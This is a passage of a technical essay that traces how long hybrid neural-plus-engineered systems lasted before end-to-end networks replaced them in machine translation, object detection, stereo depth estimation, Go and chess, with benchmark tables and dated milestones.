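| July 2006 | Each word, given the words before it | Spanish–English speeches | 40.62 | 41.45 |
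| November 2006 | Each word, given the words before it | Japanese–English tourist phrases | 15.11 | 15.73 |
| November 2006 | Each word, given the words before it | Italian–English tourist phrases | 35.55 | 37.41 |
| 2014 | Phrase pairs | English–French news | 33.30 | 33.87 |
| 2014 | Phrase pairs, plus a neural language model | English–French news | 33.30 | 34.64 |
| 2014 | Whole sentence pairs | English–French news | 33.30 | 36.5 |

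On the English–French test, the gain was much larger when the network scored whole sentences. Part of that gain came from using five networks, but rescoring with one still gave 35.85.

There was room for more. Had some perfect judge picked the best of the 1,000 candidates each time, Sutskever and colleagues estimate that the score would have been about 45. Nor was 36.5 a record: the best entry in that year's public contest scored 37.0 when they measured it in the same way. (The contest's own website gave that entry 35.8, using different settings.)

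### The same network without the phrase table

A network that can say how probable a translation is, one word after another, can also write one. Sutskever and colleagues simply let theirs do so. One network reads the source sentence and condenses it into a list of numbers v, and the other writes the translation word by word:

P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Their five networks together scored 34.81 this way, without a phrase table or a separate language model, and beat the phrase-based baseline's 33.30. The same networks scored 36.5 as rescorers, so in 2014 the hybrid was the better use of them by 1.7 points.

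The pure system was also handicapped by its vocabulary of 80,000 target words. It wrote a placeholder for any other word, so the surname of an Audi board member became "UNK". It was sensitive to details such as word order, too. Reversing the source sentence raised a single network's score from about 26 to 30.6, probably because this put the first source words close to the first target words.

Researchers disagreed about how well such systems handled long sentences. Sutskever and colleagues saw no particular difficulty once they had reversed the word order of the source sentences. Koehn writes that the early designs managed short sentences "but fell apart with increasing sentence length". In his account, attention solved the problem because the network no longer had to rely on one fixed list of numbers.

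Koehn describes two neural translation designs from 1997 as strikingly similar to those of 2017, but computers at the time were only powerful enough to train them on toy examples. Researchers then left the approach alone for almost two decades, while phrase-based translation became useful in practice.

### Three years of the WMT contest

The field's main public test is the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where teams translate the same news stories and people rank the translations. Koehn reports that only one pure neural system took part in 2015, and that it was competitive but lost to statistical systems. In 2016 neural systems won in almost all language pairs, and in 2017 almost all the entries were neural.

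Sennrich's (2016) lecture slides, also titled *Neural Machine Translation*, give the University of Edinburgh's English–German results for the same period. All the scores are for the same set of sentences from 2013, so differences in test difficulty don't affect comparisons between years.

| Type of system | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
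| Syntax-based (uses grammatical structure) | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | none | none | 18.9 | 24.7 |

The 2015 neural score came from the University of Montréal, so the jump of almost six points reflects a change of laboratory as well as a year of progress. Even so, Edinburgh's phrase-based system had gained just 1.2 points in three years.

Koehn names two refinements that helped put neural systems ahead. The first was splitting rare words into pieces, which lets a network spell out names that weren't in its training data. The second was back-translation, which removed much of the advantage in data that phrase-based systems had. Those systems could learn from any amount of text in the target language through their language models, while neural systems needed translated pairs. With back-translation, engineers machine-translate ordinary text from the target language into the source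 language and train on the resulting pairs. Edinburgh made two million extra sentence pairs this way for its 2016 English-to-Russian entry.

"Almost all language pairs" is a slight overstatement. Sennrich lists the official human rankings for ten translation directions in 2016. A pure neural system ranked first alone in four of them, to and from German and Czech, and tied for first in three more, to and from Romanian and into Finnish. From Finnish to English, four systems tied for first, including Edinburgh's phrase-based system.

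A hybrid led in Russian-to-English translation. In English-to-Russian, human judges preferred a rule-based system from the company PROMT, even though it scored only 22.3 BLEU to the 26.0 of Edinburgh's neural system. BLEU evidently undervalued at least one kind of system, so a BLEU lead of about a point between different designs needs support from human judges.

Some evidence suggests the crossover came a little earlier. Sennrich cites an analysis of IWSLT 2015, a contest in translating spoken language, in which people corrected the output of phrase-based and neural systems. Not counting moved words, the phrase-based output needed about 28 corrections per 100 words and the neural output about 22. But this analysis compares only two systems in one contest, and the 2016 WMT results cover many more.

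### A hybrid that won in 2016

The hybrid that did so well on Russian came from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań and the University of Edinburgh. In *The AMU-UEDIN Submission to the WMT16 News Translation Task*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Sennrich (2016) used Edinburgh's neural translation models as features in a phrase-based system.

Combining phrase-based and neural systems made sense because they make different mistakes. Sennrich's slides include a German sentence about officials of the Fed, the US central bank, who reversed some cuts. The phrase-based system kept "Fed" but translated the reversal as making the cuts. The neural system translated the reversal correctly but changed the Fed officials to "FedEx officials".

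A phrase-based search considers thousands of partial translations, and scoring each one with a large network would take far too long. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues therefore used the ordinary features for the first selection. The search extends its partial translations by one phrase each, temporarily gives the new phrases a neural score of zero, and keeps at most 1,000 of the results. The neural models then score these in one batch, and the search uses the corrected totals for the next step. This lets the network influence which translations the search builds, unlike rescoring finished lists.

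Each neural model entered the sum as a feature with its own weight. The graphics cards had only 4 gigabytes of memory, enough for three of Edinburgh's four models in one translation direction and two in the other.

| System, 2016 test | Russian to English, BLEU | English to Russian, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based alone | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| Pure neural, all four models | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| Pure neural, same models as in the hybrid | 27.8 | 25.3 |
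| Hybrid entered in the contest | 29.1 | 25.3 |
| Hybrid after the contest | 29.9 | 25.9 |

From Russian to English, the hybrid beat the best pure neural system by 1.1 BLEU points and its own phrase-based part by 1.6. Human judges also ranked the hybrid higher, in first or second place, with the neural system in fourth or fifth. An entry from Canada's National Research Council had the same BLEU score as the hybrid but ranked slightly lower. From English to Russian, the pure neural system led by 0.7 points, but the judges found no clear difference between the two.

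The quality of the phrase-based half probably explains the difference. From Russian to English, it scored only half a point below the neural system, so it could add a lot to the hybrid. From English to Russian, it scored more than three points below, and the hybrid scored the same as its two neural models did on their own.

After the contest, the team built a version that got around the memory limit by averaging the weights of several saved copies of the neural model into a single model, a method they had expected to fail. For Russian to English, the average of ten copies scored 28.1, slightly more than the four separate models. With this averaged model as its neural feature, the hybrid reached 29.9, a new record for that direction.

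The hybrid was much slower than the phrase-based system alone. It translated 4.83 words per second with three graphics processors, while the phrase-based system translated 40.30 on ordinary processors running 24 threads. A 25-word sentence would take about five seconds instead of about 0.6. Hybrids of this kind were getting faster, though. An earlier attempt had run at 0.19 words per second, and Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues thought that a smaller search might be a good deal faster than theirs.

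The field probably left hybrids because the extra point took a lot of work to maintain, even though hybrids still worked. The Russian–English hybrid needed everything the old design needed, including a separate language model for each of sixteen sources of English text, plus a neural translator. The neural translator was also the part improving quickly, and a team that worked only on it could drop the rest, at least where it had plenty of translated text to train on.

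### Google's switch

Translation products switched to neural systems within months of the contest. In September 2016, Google replaced the phrase-based system behind Chinese-to-English translation in Google Translate with a neural one. In November, it extended neural translation to eight languages paired with English. Neural translators needed a lot of computing power, but Google had the hardware to run them fast enough.

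According to Koehn, only a few entries in the 2017 contest were not neural systems. General-purpose language models have since learned to translate too. When one replaces a dedicated neural translator, one end-to-end system replaces another, so this doesn't affect how long the hybrid stage lasted.

### Ten years or two

| Event | Date in text translation | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First hybrid win | 2006 at the earliest; 2014 for large gains that many groups noticed | The 2006 tests used the teams' own baselines |
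| First end-to-end system | 2014 | Similar designs from 1997 handled only toy examples |
| Benchmark crossover | 2016 | Neural output was already better in one 2015 comparison; a hybrid still led from Russian to English in 2016 |
| Deployment crossover | From late 2016 | This is Google's date; other companies may have switched later |
| Last-part removal | 2016 to 2017 | Leading systems still split text into words and word pieces by a separate procedure |

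The separate procedure for splitting text passes the leftover-part test, since Sutskever and colleagues' translator worked without word pieces, if less well on names.

The hybrid stage lasted about ten years, counted from 2006. That start date may not meet the rule that a hybrid has to beat the best classical system, because the teams of 2006 showed only that a neural feature improved the systems they had access to. The gain of more than two points over a strong baseline in 2008 is better evidence, and counting from then would make the stage eight years long.

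Counted from 2014, the hybrid period lasted about two years. That starting date is closer to the one chosen for speech recognition, since the neural language model of 2006 was only one feature among eight and few groups used it. But it improved translations for years before anybody could build a working end-to-end translator, and a forecaster in 2010 would have had no good reason to leave it out. The ten-year figure, counted from 2006, is therefore the better estimate of how long neural parts can be useful inside an engineered system, while the two-year figure better estimates how long that system lasts once its networks can score a whole sentence.

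## How long hybrids lasted in computer vision

Speech recognition and translation went through a hybrid stage, but image classification, the task of naming the main object in a photograph, mostly skipped it. Until 2012, most systems classified images in two steps. Hand-designed formulas, such as SIFT and HOG, counted how often edges ran in each direction in small blocks of the image. A statistical classifier, often a support vector machine, then learned to use those counts to tell the categories apart.

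*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) replaced both steps with one network, AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs to go from pixels to one of 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses per photograph, the AlexNet entry missed the right category 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Some networks in the winning entry had trained on additional photographs, but without those networks the error rate was still 16.4 percent.

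Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) recall in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that researchers already made heavy use of convolutional networks in the 1990s. These networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, then fell out of fashion as researchers turned to support vector machines.

Hybrids that put an older classifier on top of AlexNet's features came after AlexNet had won. In 2013, Jeff Donahue and colleagues used the network as a fixed feature extractor for other tasks, such as recognising types of scene. This suited people with too few labelled pictures to train a large network themselves, but it was a side development. A hybrid stage is therefore not inevitable. Image classification probably didn't need one because its pipeline was so short. The output is a single label, and a network that already produces good features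 needs only one more layer to predict it.

### R-CNN joins four parts

Object detection is harder than image classification because the system has to draw a box around every object and name it. Girshick and colleagues report that researchers at the 2012 ImageNet workshop vigorously debated how far AlexNet's success would carry over to detection. They built R-CNN, a hybrid that works in four steps, to answer that question.

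- An engineered procedure called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
- The program stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels, and a network like AlexNet turns it into 4,096 numbers.
- A separate support vector machine for each category scores those numbers.
- Non-maximum suppression deletes duplicate boxes within each category.

Researchers compare detectors by average precision (AP), which is 100 for a perfect detector. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object closely enough, and a second box on the same object counts as a mistake. AP combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, averaged over categories. The PASCAL VOC tests use a single overlap requirement. The later COCO test averages over several, most of them stricter, so its scores tend to be lower.

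On the 2010 VOC test, R-CNN scored 53.7. A system that used the same region proposals with hand-designed features scored 35.1, and the best earlier entry scored 40.4. Adjusting the box edges at the end added 3.5 points to R-CNN's score, so most of the improvement came from the network's features.

R-CNN had a data advantage because its network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs before training on the much smaller VOC set. The older systems used hand-designed features, which don't learn from examples, so they could gain less from those photographs. It seems fair to date the first hybrid win to 2013.

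Other detectors of the time had fewer engineered parts and did much worse. Christian Szegedy and colleagues trained a network to output box positions directly. It scored 30.5 on the 2007 VOC test, compared with 58.5 for R-CNN. As in translation a year later, a good network was more useful inside an engineered system than on its own.

R-CNN was slow, though, at 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor. It also depended on hand-picked settings. When training the support vector machines, Girshick and colleagues labelled a region as background if it overlapped a real object by less than 0.3. The score fell by five points when they raised this threshold to 0.5 and by four when they set it to zero.

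### Two parts go in 2015

*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) ran the network once over the whole image and then cut out the features for each region, instead of running the network 2,000 times. It also replaced the support vector machines with an output layer trained together with the rest of the network, which raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.8 points.

A few months later, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced selective search with a small network that proposed regions from the same features the classifier used. All three detectors in this table use the same large network, so R-CNN scores higher here than in its original version.

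| Detector | Proposing regions | Classifying regions | Removing duplicates | AP, VOC 2007 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | engineered | support vector machines | engineered | 66.0 | 47 s, plus proposals |
| Fast R-CNN | engineered | network | engineered | 66.9 | 1.8 s |
| Faster R-CNN | network | network | engineered | 69.9 | 0.2 s |

Moving these parts into the network made detection more than 200 times faster and about four points more accurate. The move took two years and left only one hand-written step.

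### Why the duplicate rule resisted

*Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) traces the practice of merging overlapping boxes back to at least 1994. The standard rule accepts the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a fixed threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

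The rule fails in crowds. Suppose two people stand close together and the detector returns three boxes, each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, at the same height in the picture. Box A fits the first person and has the highest score. Box B fits the second person and lies 25 pixels to the right of A. Box C is a duplicate detection of the first person and lies 30 pixels to the left of A.

- A and B share 15,000 of 25,000 pixels, an overlap of 0.60.
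- A and C share 14,000 of 26,000 pixels, an overlap of 0.54.

Any threshold low enough to delete the duplicate also deletes the second person. A threshold of 0.57 is worse because it deletes the second person and keeps the duplicate.

The detector produces duplicate boxes because it scores each box separately. Two nearly identical boxes contain almost the same pixels, so they get almost the same score, and the usual training rewards this by labelling near misses as correct. Hosang and colleagues concluded that a detector can do without the rule that removes duplicates only if its training penalises a second box on the same object and the network processes neighbouring boxes together.

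Hosang and colleagues built a network with both properties. It receives only the detector's boxes and their scores, compares each box with its overlapping neighbours in 16 successive blocks of layers, and lowers the scores of duplicates. They report improvements over the hand-written rule on pedestrians and on COCO. But they trained the network separately from the detector, so the result was a cascade.

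### DETR matches boxes to objects

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, May 2020) combined both properties in one detector, DETR. The network always makes a fixed number of predictions, many more than an image usually has objects. Each prediction is either a box with a category or "no object".

During training, an algorithm finds the cheapest way to pair the real objects with the predictions:

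σ̂ = argmin_σ Σᵢ L(yᵢ, ŷ_σ(i)).

Here yᵢ is the i-th real object, with the list filled up to N by "no object" entries. A pairing σ assigns a different prediction ŷ_σ(i) to each entry, and L measures how far the prediction's category and box are from the entry's. Training then pushes each prediction towards its paired entry.

If two predictions are for the same dog, only one can be paired with it, and training pushes the other towards "no object". Attention lets the network process all its predictions together, so it can learn to produce a single box for the dog, which makes suppression unnecessary.

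DETR roughly matched a Faster R-CNN that engineers had greatly improved since 2015, with clearly better results on large objects and worse results on small ones. It also trained very slowly. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv et al., 2023) reports that one version needed 500 passes through the training images to reach 43.3 AP on COCO. A successor, Deformable DETR, reached 46.2 after 50 passes, and another, DINO, reached 50.9 after 36.

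The matching probably caused some of this slowness. *YOLOv10* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that pairing each object with one prediction gives the network far fewer positive examples than older training methods, which reward several boxes per object.

It is debatable whether DETR was the first end-to-end detector. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that a few earlier methods, including the relation networks of 2017, also worked without a final non-maximum suppression step. Those methods relied on extra hand-designed inputs, such as the coordinates of proposed boxes. Earlier detectors with a similar matching step had been tested only on small datasets, so 2020 is the better date for end-to-end detection on a realistic version of the task.

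End-to-end detectors first overtook hybrids on the COCO leaderboard in 2022, when a large version of DINO took the lead with 63.3 AP, 0.2 points ahead of the best detector that still used non-maximum suppression. An end-to-end detector had matched Faster R-CNN earlier, but stronger hybrids already existed by then.

### Fast detectors drop the rule, then pick it up again

DINO was too slow for live video. Even the smaller version that Zhao and colleagues tested processed only five images per second. Most engineers who needed speed used the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, whose detectors predict all their boxes in one pass and then apply suppression.

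Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Baidu, built RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. In April 2023, they reported that it scored 53.1 AP at 108 images per second. A YOLOv8 model of similar size scored 52.9 AP at 71 images per second, though it was slightly better on small objects.

RT-DETR's speed advantage over YOLOv8 depended on counting the time taken by non-maximum suppression, which published YOLO timings usually left out. When Wang and colleagues later timed both detectors, YOLOv8 took 12.4 milliseconds per image with suppression and 8.1 without it, while RT-DETR took 9.2 in total. YOLOv8, the hybrid, therefore had the faster network but was slower overall because of its hand-written suppression rule.

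Engineers had tried to remove the suppression rule from YOLO before. *YOLOX* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a version that paired each object with one box. In an early form of the detector, this change lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, but by only 0.8 once classification and box placement had separate branches of the network. In the finished model, it still lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and reduced the speed from 90 to 74 images per second, not counting the time for suppression. Ge and colleagues kept the change as an option but left it out of their final models.

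YOLOv10, from May 2024, makes up for the shortage of positive examples by training a network with two output branches. One branch learns from several boxes per object, as in older YOLOs, and the other from a single box per object. Engineers discard the first branch after training, so the finished detector benefits from the extra positive examples but needs no suppression. In a test on a small YOLOv8, the single-box branch alone scored 43.4. Training it alongside the other branch raised the score to 44.3, compared with 44.9 for the original with suppression. The time per image fell from 7.1 milliseconds with suppression to 2.4 without it.

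*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two branches but keeps both in the released model. The single-box branch is the default, and users who want slightly higher accuracy can switch to the other branch and apply suppression.

| Detector | Year | AP on COCO with suppression | Without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX, on an older YOLOv3 base | 2021 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 0.8 |
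| YOLOv10, smallest | 2024 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 1.0 |
| YOLOv10, largest | 2024 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 0.0 |
| YOLO26, smallest | 2026 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 0.8 |
| YOLO26, largest | 2026 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 0.6 |

Wang and colleagues found that the loss shrank as their models grew, and reasoned that a small network can't extract features distinctive enough to pick out one box among near-identical neighbours. But size alone doesn't seem to close the gap, since the largest YOLO26 has nearly twice as many parameters as the largest YOLOv10 and still loses 0.6 points. The two papers' figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues compared separate training methods, while Jocher and colleagues compared two branches of one model.

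Some devices also can't run the selection step that YOLO26's default branch needs. When engineers convert the model for those devices, the software falls back to the branch with suppression.

Recent papers disagree about which YOLO was the first without suppression, but among YOLOX, YOLOv10 and YOLO26, YOLOv10 (May 2024) was the first to make this the default. Its detectors use only the single-box branch by default, and the YOLOv10 paper reports accuracy with suppression as a comparison. The review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) describes them in the same way. YOLOX had the option earlier but didn't ship it in its main models. Sapkota, Cheppally and colleagues (2026), in *YOLO26*, write that YOLO26 was first, although their own summary table credits YOLOv10 with detection free of suppression. They date the release of YOLO26 to September 2025, and Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, dates it to January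 2026, both well after YOLOv10.

The confusion may come from the versions in between. Chakrabarty's overview of the YOLO family lists YOLO11, YOLOv12 and YOLOv13, released in 2024 and 2025, as using non-maximum suppression again.

### Stereo depth

Stereo depth estimation went through the same change faster. Two cameras side by side photograph a scene, and nearby objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones. A system can use a pixel's shift d to compute the distance as f · B / d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras.

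The classical pipeline scored each possible shift of every pixel by how badly the small patches around the original and shifted points matched. An optimiser then searched for shifts that had low scores and varied smoothly across the image, and several clean-up steps followed.

Žbontar and LeCun (2014), in *Computing the Stereo Matching Cost with a Convolutional Neural Network*, replaced only the matching cost. They trained a network to judge whether two patches show the same point and kept the existing optimiser and clean-up steps. On the KITTI test of street scenes filmed from a car, the estimated shift was off by more than three pixels at 2.61 percent of pixels, compared with about 2.8 percent for the best classical system.

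In 2015, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues trained an end-to-end network, DispNet, using a large set of computer-generated scenes. It was about a thousand times faster than the hybrid but less accurate. *End-to-End Learning of Geometry and Context for Deep Stereo Regression* (Kendall, Martirosyan and colleagues, 2017) introduced GC-Net, which overtook the hybrids.

GC-Net keeps the outline of the old pipeline. It still considers every shift at every pixel, but learned filters do the smoothing. The difficult step is the final choice, because picking the shift with the lowest cost blocks the training signal in the same way as deleting boxes. GC-Net turns the costs into probabilities and takes an average instead:

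d̂ = Σ_d d · p(d).

If shifts of 10, 11 and 12 pixels have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the answer is their weighted average, 11. A small change in any shift's mismatch score changes the answer slightly, so the error signal can reach every earlier layer.

| System | Year | Type | KITTI 2012 error, % | KITTI 2015 error, % | Time per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žbontar and LeCun, first version | 2014 | hybrid | 2.61 | not tested | 100 s |
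| Žbontar and LeCun, improved | 2015 | hybrid | 2.43 | 3.89 | 67 s |
| DispNet | 2015 | end-to-end | not tested here | 4.34 | 0.06 s |
| GC-Net | 2017 | end-to-end | 1.77 | 2.87 | 0.9 s |

The 2012 figures cover only points visible to both cameras, while the 2015 figures cover all points. GC-Net also beat newer hybrids from other groups, which had reached about 3.4 percent on the 2015 test by early 2017. It learned from more data than the older hybrid, because it trained on the computer-generated scenes before KITTI. The older hybrid needed less data, since a single street scene supplies a great many pairs of patches.

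### The dates for three tasks

| Event | Image classification | Object detection | Stereo depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hybrid win | None before the end-to-end win | 2013 | 2014 |
| First end-to-end system | 2012 on large photograph collections | 2020, or 2017 on a looser reading | 2015 |
| Benchmark crossover | 2012 | 2022 on accuracy alone, 2023 at video speed | 2017 |
| Deployment crossover | Unknown | Unknown, but unlikely before 2024 | Unknown |
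| Last-part removal | 2012 | 2022 in the most accurate detectors; 2024 in YOLO, then reversed until YOLO26 | 2017, apart from aligning the two pictures |

The deployment row is mostly empty because research papers rarely report which methods products use. There is some indirect evidence for detection. Jocher and colleagues, whose company Ultralytics maintains much of the YOLO family, call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, and its standard models all relied on non-maximum suppression until YOLOv10.

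The hybrid stage lasted no time in image classification, three years in stereo depth and nine to ten years in object detection. The detection figure depends on counting Faster R-CNN as a hybrid, which it is by the leftover-part test because it relies on non-maximum suppression. But by 2015 a network already did everything else, and Hosang and colleagues described the field as having moved towards end-to-end learning by then.

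If Faster R-CNN counts as end-to-end, the benchmark crossover in detection came in 2015, two years after R-CNN. The most accurate detectors then dropped their last engineered part seven years after the crossover, and the YOLO family did so nine years after it. In stereo depth and image classification, the network that won the benchmark also removed the last engineered stage, so the two dates are the same. In detection, most of the engineered parts survived for about two years, but detectors still needed at least one for about nine to ten years.

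## How long hybrids lasted in Go and chess

The last engineered part of an object detector was a short rule for deleting duplicate boxes. In Go and chess programs, learning hasn't replaced the search, which contributes far more to the result than that rule did. These programs have five parts.

- Board features describe the position to the rest of the program. They can be a plain list of pieces or include facts an engineer thought useful, such as which pieces are under threat.
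- The evaluation estimates who is winning.
- The move choice picks out the moves worth considering.
- The search tries possible continuations and works back from their results to the best move now.
- The rules determine which moves are legal and what position each move leads to.

### Go networks that played without search

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. There are 361 possible first moves, and counting stones gives little idea of who is ahead, so nobody had written a good function for evaluating positions. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) describes how the best programs instead used Monte-Carlo tree search, which finishes the game many times from a given position, using random or quickly chosen moves, and favours positions that usually lead to a win. These programs had reached the level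 of strong amateurs but not professionals.

Researchers had tried small neural networks in Go since 1994, with modest success. Two papers from December 2014 used much deeper networks. Both teams trained a network on recorded games to predict a strong player's next move, then had it play the move it rated most likely, without any search. The second paper was *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Maddison, Huang and colleagues.

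| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 12 |
| Expert moves predicted correctly | 41 to 44% | 55% |
| Wins against GNU Go, an older program | 85 to 91% | 97% |
| Wins against Fuego 1.1, a tree-search program, at 10 seconds per move | 12 to 14% | 33% |

The network won far less often when its opponent searched more. Against Pachi, another tree-search program, the larger network won 47 percent of games when Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move and 11 percent when it simulated 100,000.

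Maddison and colleagues then added their own search to the network. The network took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, much slower than the search, so the search continued without waiting and used the network's output when it arrived. The combination beat the network alone in 68 percent of games with 10,000 simulated games per move, and in 87 percent with 100,000. These results were promising, but they don't show that the hybrid could beat the best classical program.

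### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

That win came with AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) at Google DeepMind introduced in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. It learned first from human games and then from games against itself. Its policy network suggested moves, and its value network evaluated positions. Engineers still designed the board features, and the search still used simulated games alongside the value network.

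The search repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 0.6 and a quiet move 0.1. After 100 tries, the search has tried the capture 80 times, with an average result of 0.45, and the quiet move 20 times, with an average of 0.55. With c = 1, the capture scores 0.52 and the quiet move 0.60, so the search tries the quiet move next, even though the network gave the capture a higher probability.

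AlphaGo won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. Without search, its networks only matched the best earlier programs, so most of its lead over them came from search. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It dropped the human games, the designed board features and the simulated games, and merged the two networks into one. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It still used search, in training as well as in play. During training, the search, guided by the current network, usually found better moves than the network's first choice, and the network learned to predict those moves.

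AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, according to DeepMind (2017). Its rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points means an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

or about 76 percent for a lead of 200. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. A more general version, AlphaZero, was slightly stronger still, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero also learned its own model of what each move leads to, in place of programmed rules, but it used that model inside a tree search.

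### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Chess already had very strong classical programs. One of them, Stockfish, combined a hand-written evaluation with alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play as soon as it proves worse than an alternative already found.

In December 2017, DeepMind reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 64–36 without losing a game. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

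Stockfish's developers objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. It ran 64 threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, and it had no book of opening moves. The two programs also used different kinds of hardware, so any comparison of their computing power is debatable.

These objections mattered because the margin was small. A score of 64–36 corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points, so better settings for Stockfish could have closed much of the gap. In 2018, DeepMind published a longer match with a normal tournament clock and more memory for Stockfish, though the version of Stockfish was no longer the latest. AlphaZero won again, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 points.

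### Leela wins, then Stockfish returns

Both matches were private. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaZero's design, made a public test possible by competing in the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ends each season with a 100-game final. Leela won Seasons 15 and 17, the only two seasons after 2018 missing from the list of Stockfish's wins in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

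| Season | Dates | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish–Leela final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Nov 2018–Feb 2019 | hand-written | 50.5–49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | hand-written | Leela won |
| 17 | early 2020 | hand-written | Leela won |
| 18 | May–July 2020 | hand-written | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | Aug–Oct 2020 | network and hand-written | 54.5–45.5 |
| 23 | Aug–Nov 2022 | network and hand-written | 58.5–41.5 |
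| 25 | Aug–Oct 2023 | network | 52–48 |
| 28 | June–Sept 2025 | network | 57.5–42.5 |

Stockfish regained the title in Season 18 with a fully hand-written evaluation. Its developers did not add a neural network until 6 August 2020. By then, the classical design and AlphaZero's design had been roughly level for about eighteen months.

The new network was an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a design Yu Nasu published in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network took over the evaluation and left the alpha-beta search in place. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports gains over the hand-written evaluation of about 93 Elo points in fast games on one thread and 89 in slower games on eight. Stockfish 12, the next release, used the network by default.

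Tests against an engine's own previous version can exaggerate its gains against other opponents. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports a 600-game tournament between Leela, an early NNUE version of Stockfish, and Stockfish 11. Leela won so narrowly that the three were practically indistinguishable. In the first final after adopting NNUE, Stockfish did only one point better than in the previous final. Its longer record is more persuasive, since it has won every season from 18 to 29.

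### Why a small network with a fast search can win

An NNUE saves work because a chess move changes very little of the board. Its first layer adds up one list of numbers wᵢ for each piece on its square, with separate lists for different positions of the king:

h = b + Σᵢ wᵢ.

If a knight moves, the engine doesn't need to add everything up again. It subtracts the list for the old square and adds the list for the new one:

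h′ = h − w_old + w_new.

A capture takes one more subtraction, and a king move needs a larger update. The remaining layers are small. A network like this runs well on ordinary processors, because sending each position to a graphics card would take more time than the card could save.

Copeland gives a speed of more than 50 million positions per second for the NNUE version. That was half the speed of the old Stockfish but about 500 times Leela's. If each extra half-move, meaning one player's turn, multiplies the number of positions by b, then a search that examines k times as many positions can look

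log k / log b

half-moves further ahead. With k = 500 and b = 3, chosen for illustration, that is between five and six half-moves. With b = 10, it is fewer than three. Leela's search is more selective, so a position examined by one engine isn't worth exactly as much as a position examined by the other, but a factor of 500 leaves plenty of room for that.

In chess, those extra half-moves often reveal which move is better. A sequence of captures can turn a bad-looking position into a win, and a search that reaches the end of the sequence needs only a simple evaluation to detect that one side is a queen ahead. A small network can therefore be less accurate than a large one in any single position and still lead to a better move if its speed allows a deeper search. Go has many more legal moves and no simple count of material, so extra speed adds less depth and a weak evaluation does more harm.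 This is probably why no fast classical search regained the lead in Go as one did in chess.

Stockfish's small network also benefits from Leela's large one. Stockfish's developers trained the Stockfish 18 network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all the training positions. Leela's large network is too slow to run inside Stockfish's search, but its speed matters much less during training.

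### The hand-written evaluation leaves, and designed features return

Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation when it added a neural network in 2020. A further change that same day limited the network to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, 2020). Stockfish used the hand-written evaluation for the other positions because it was faster, and it was good enough when one side was far ahead.

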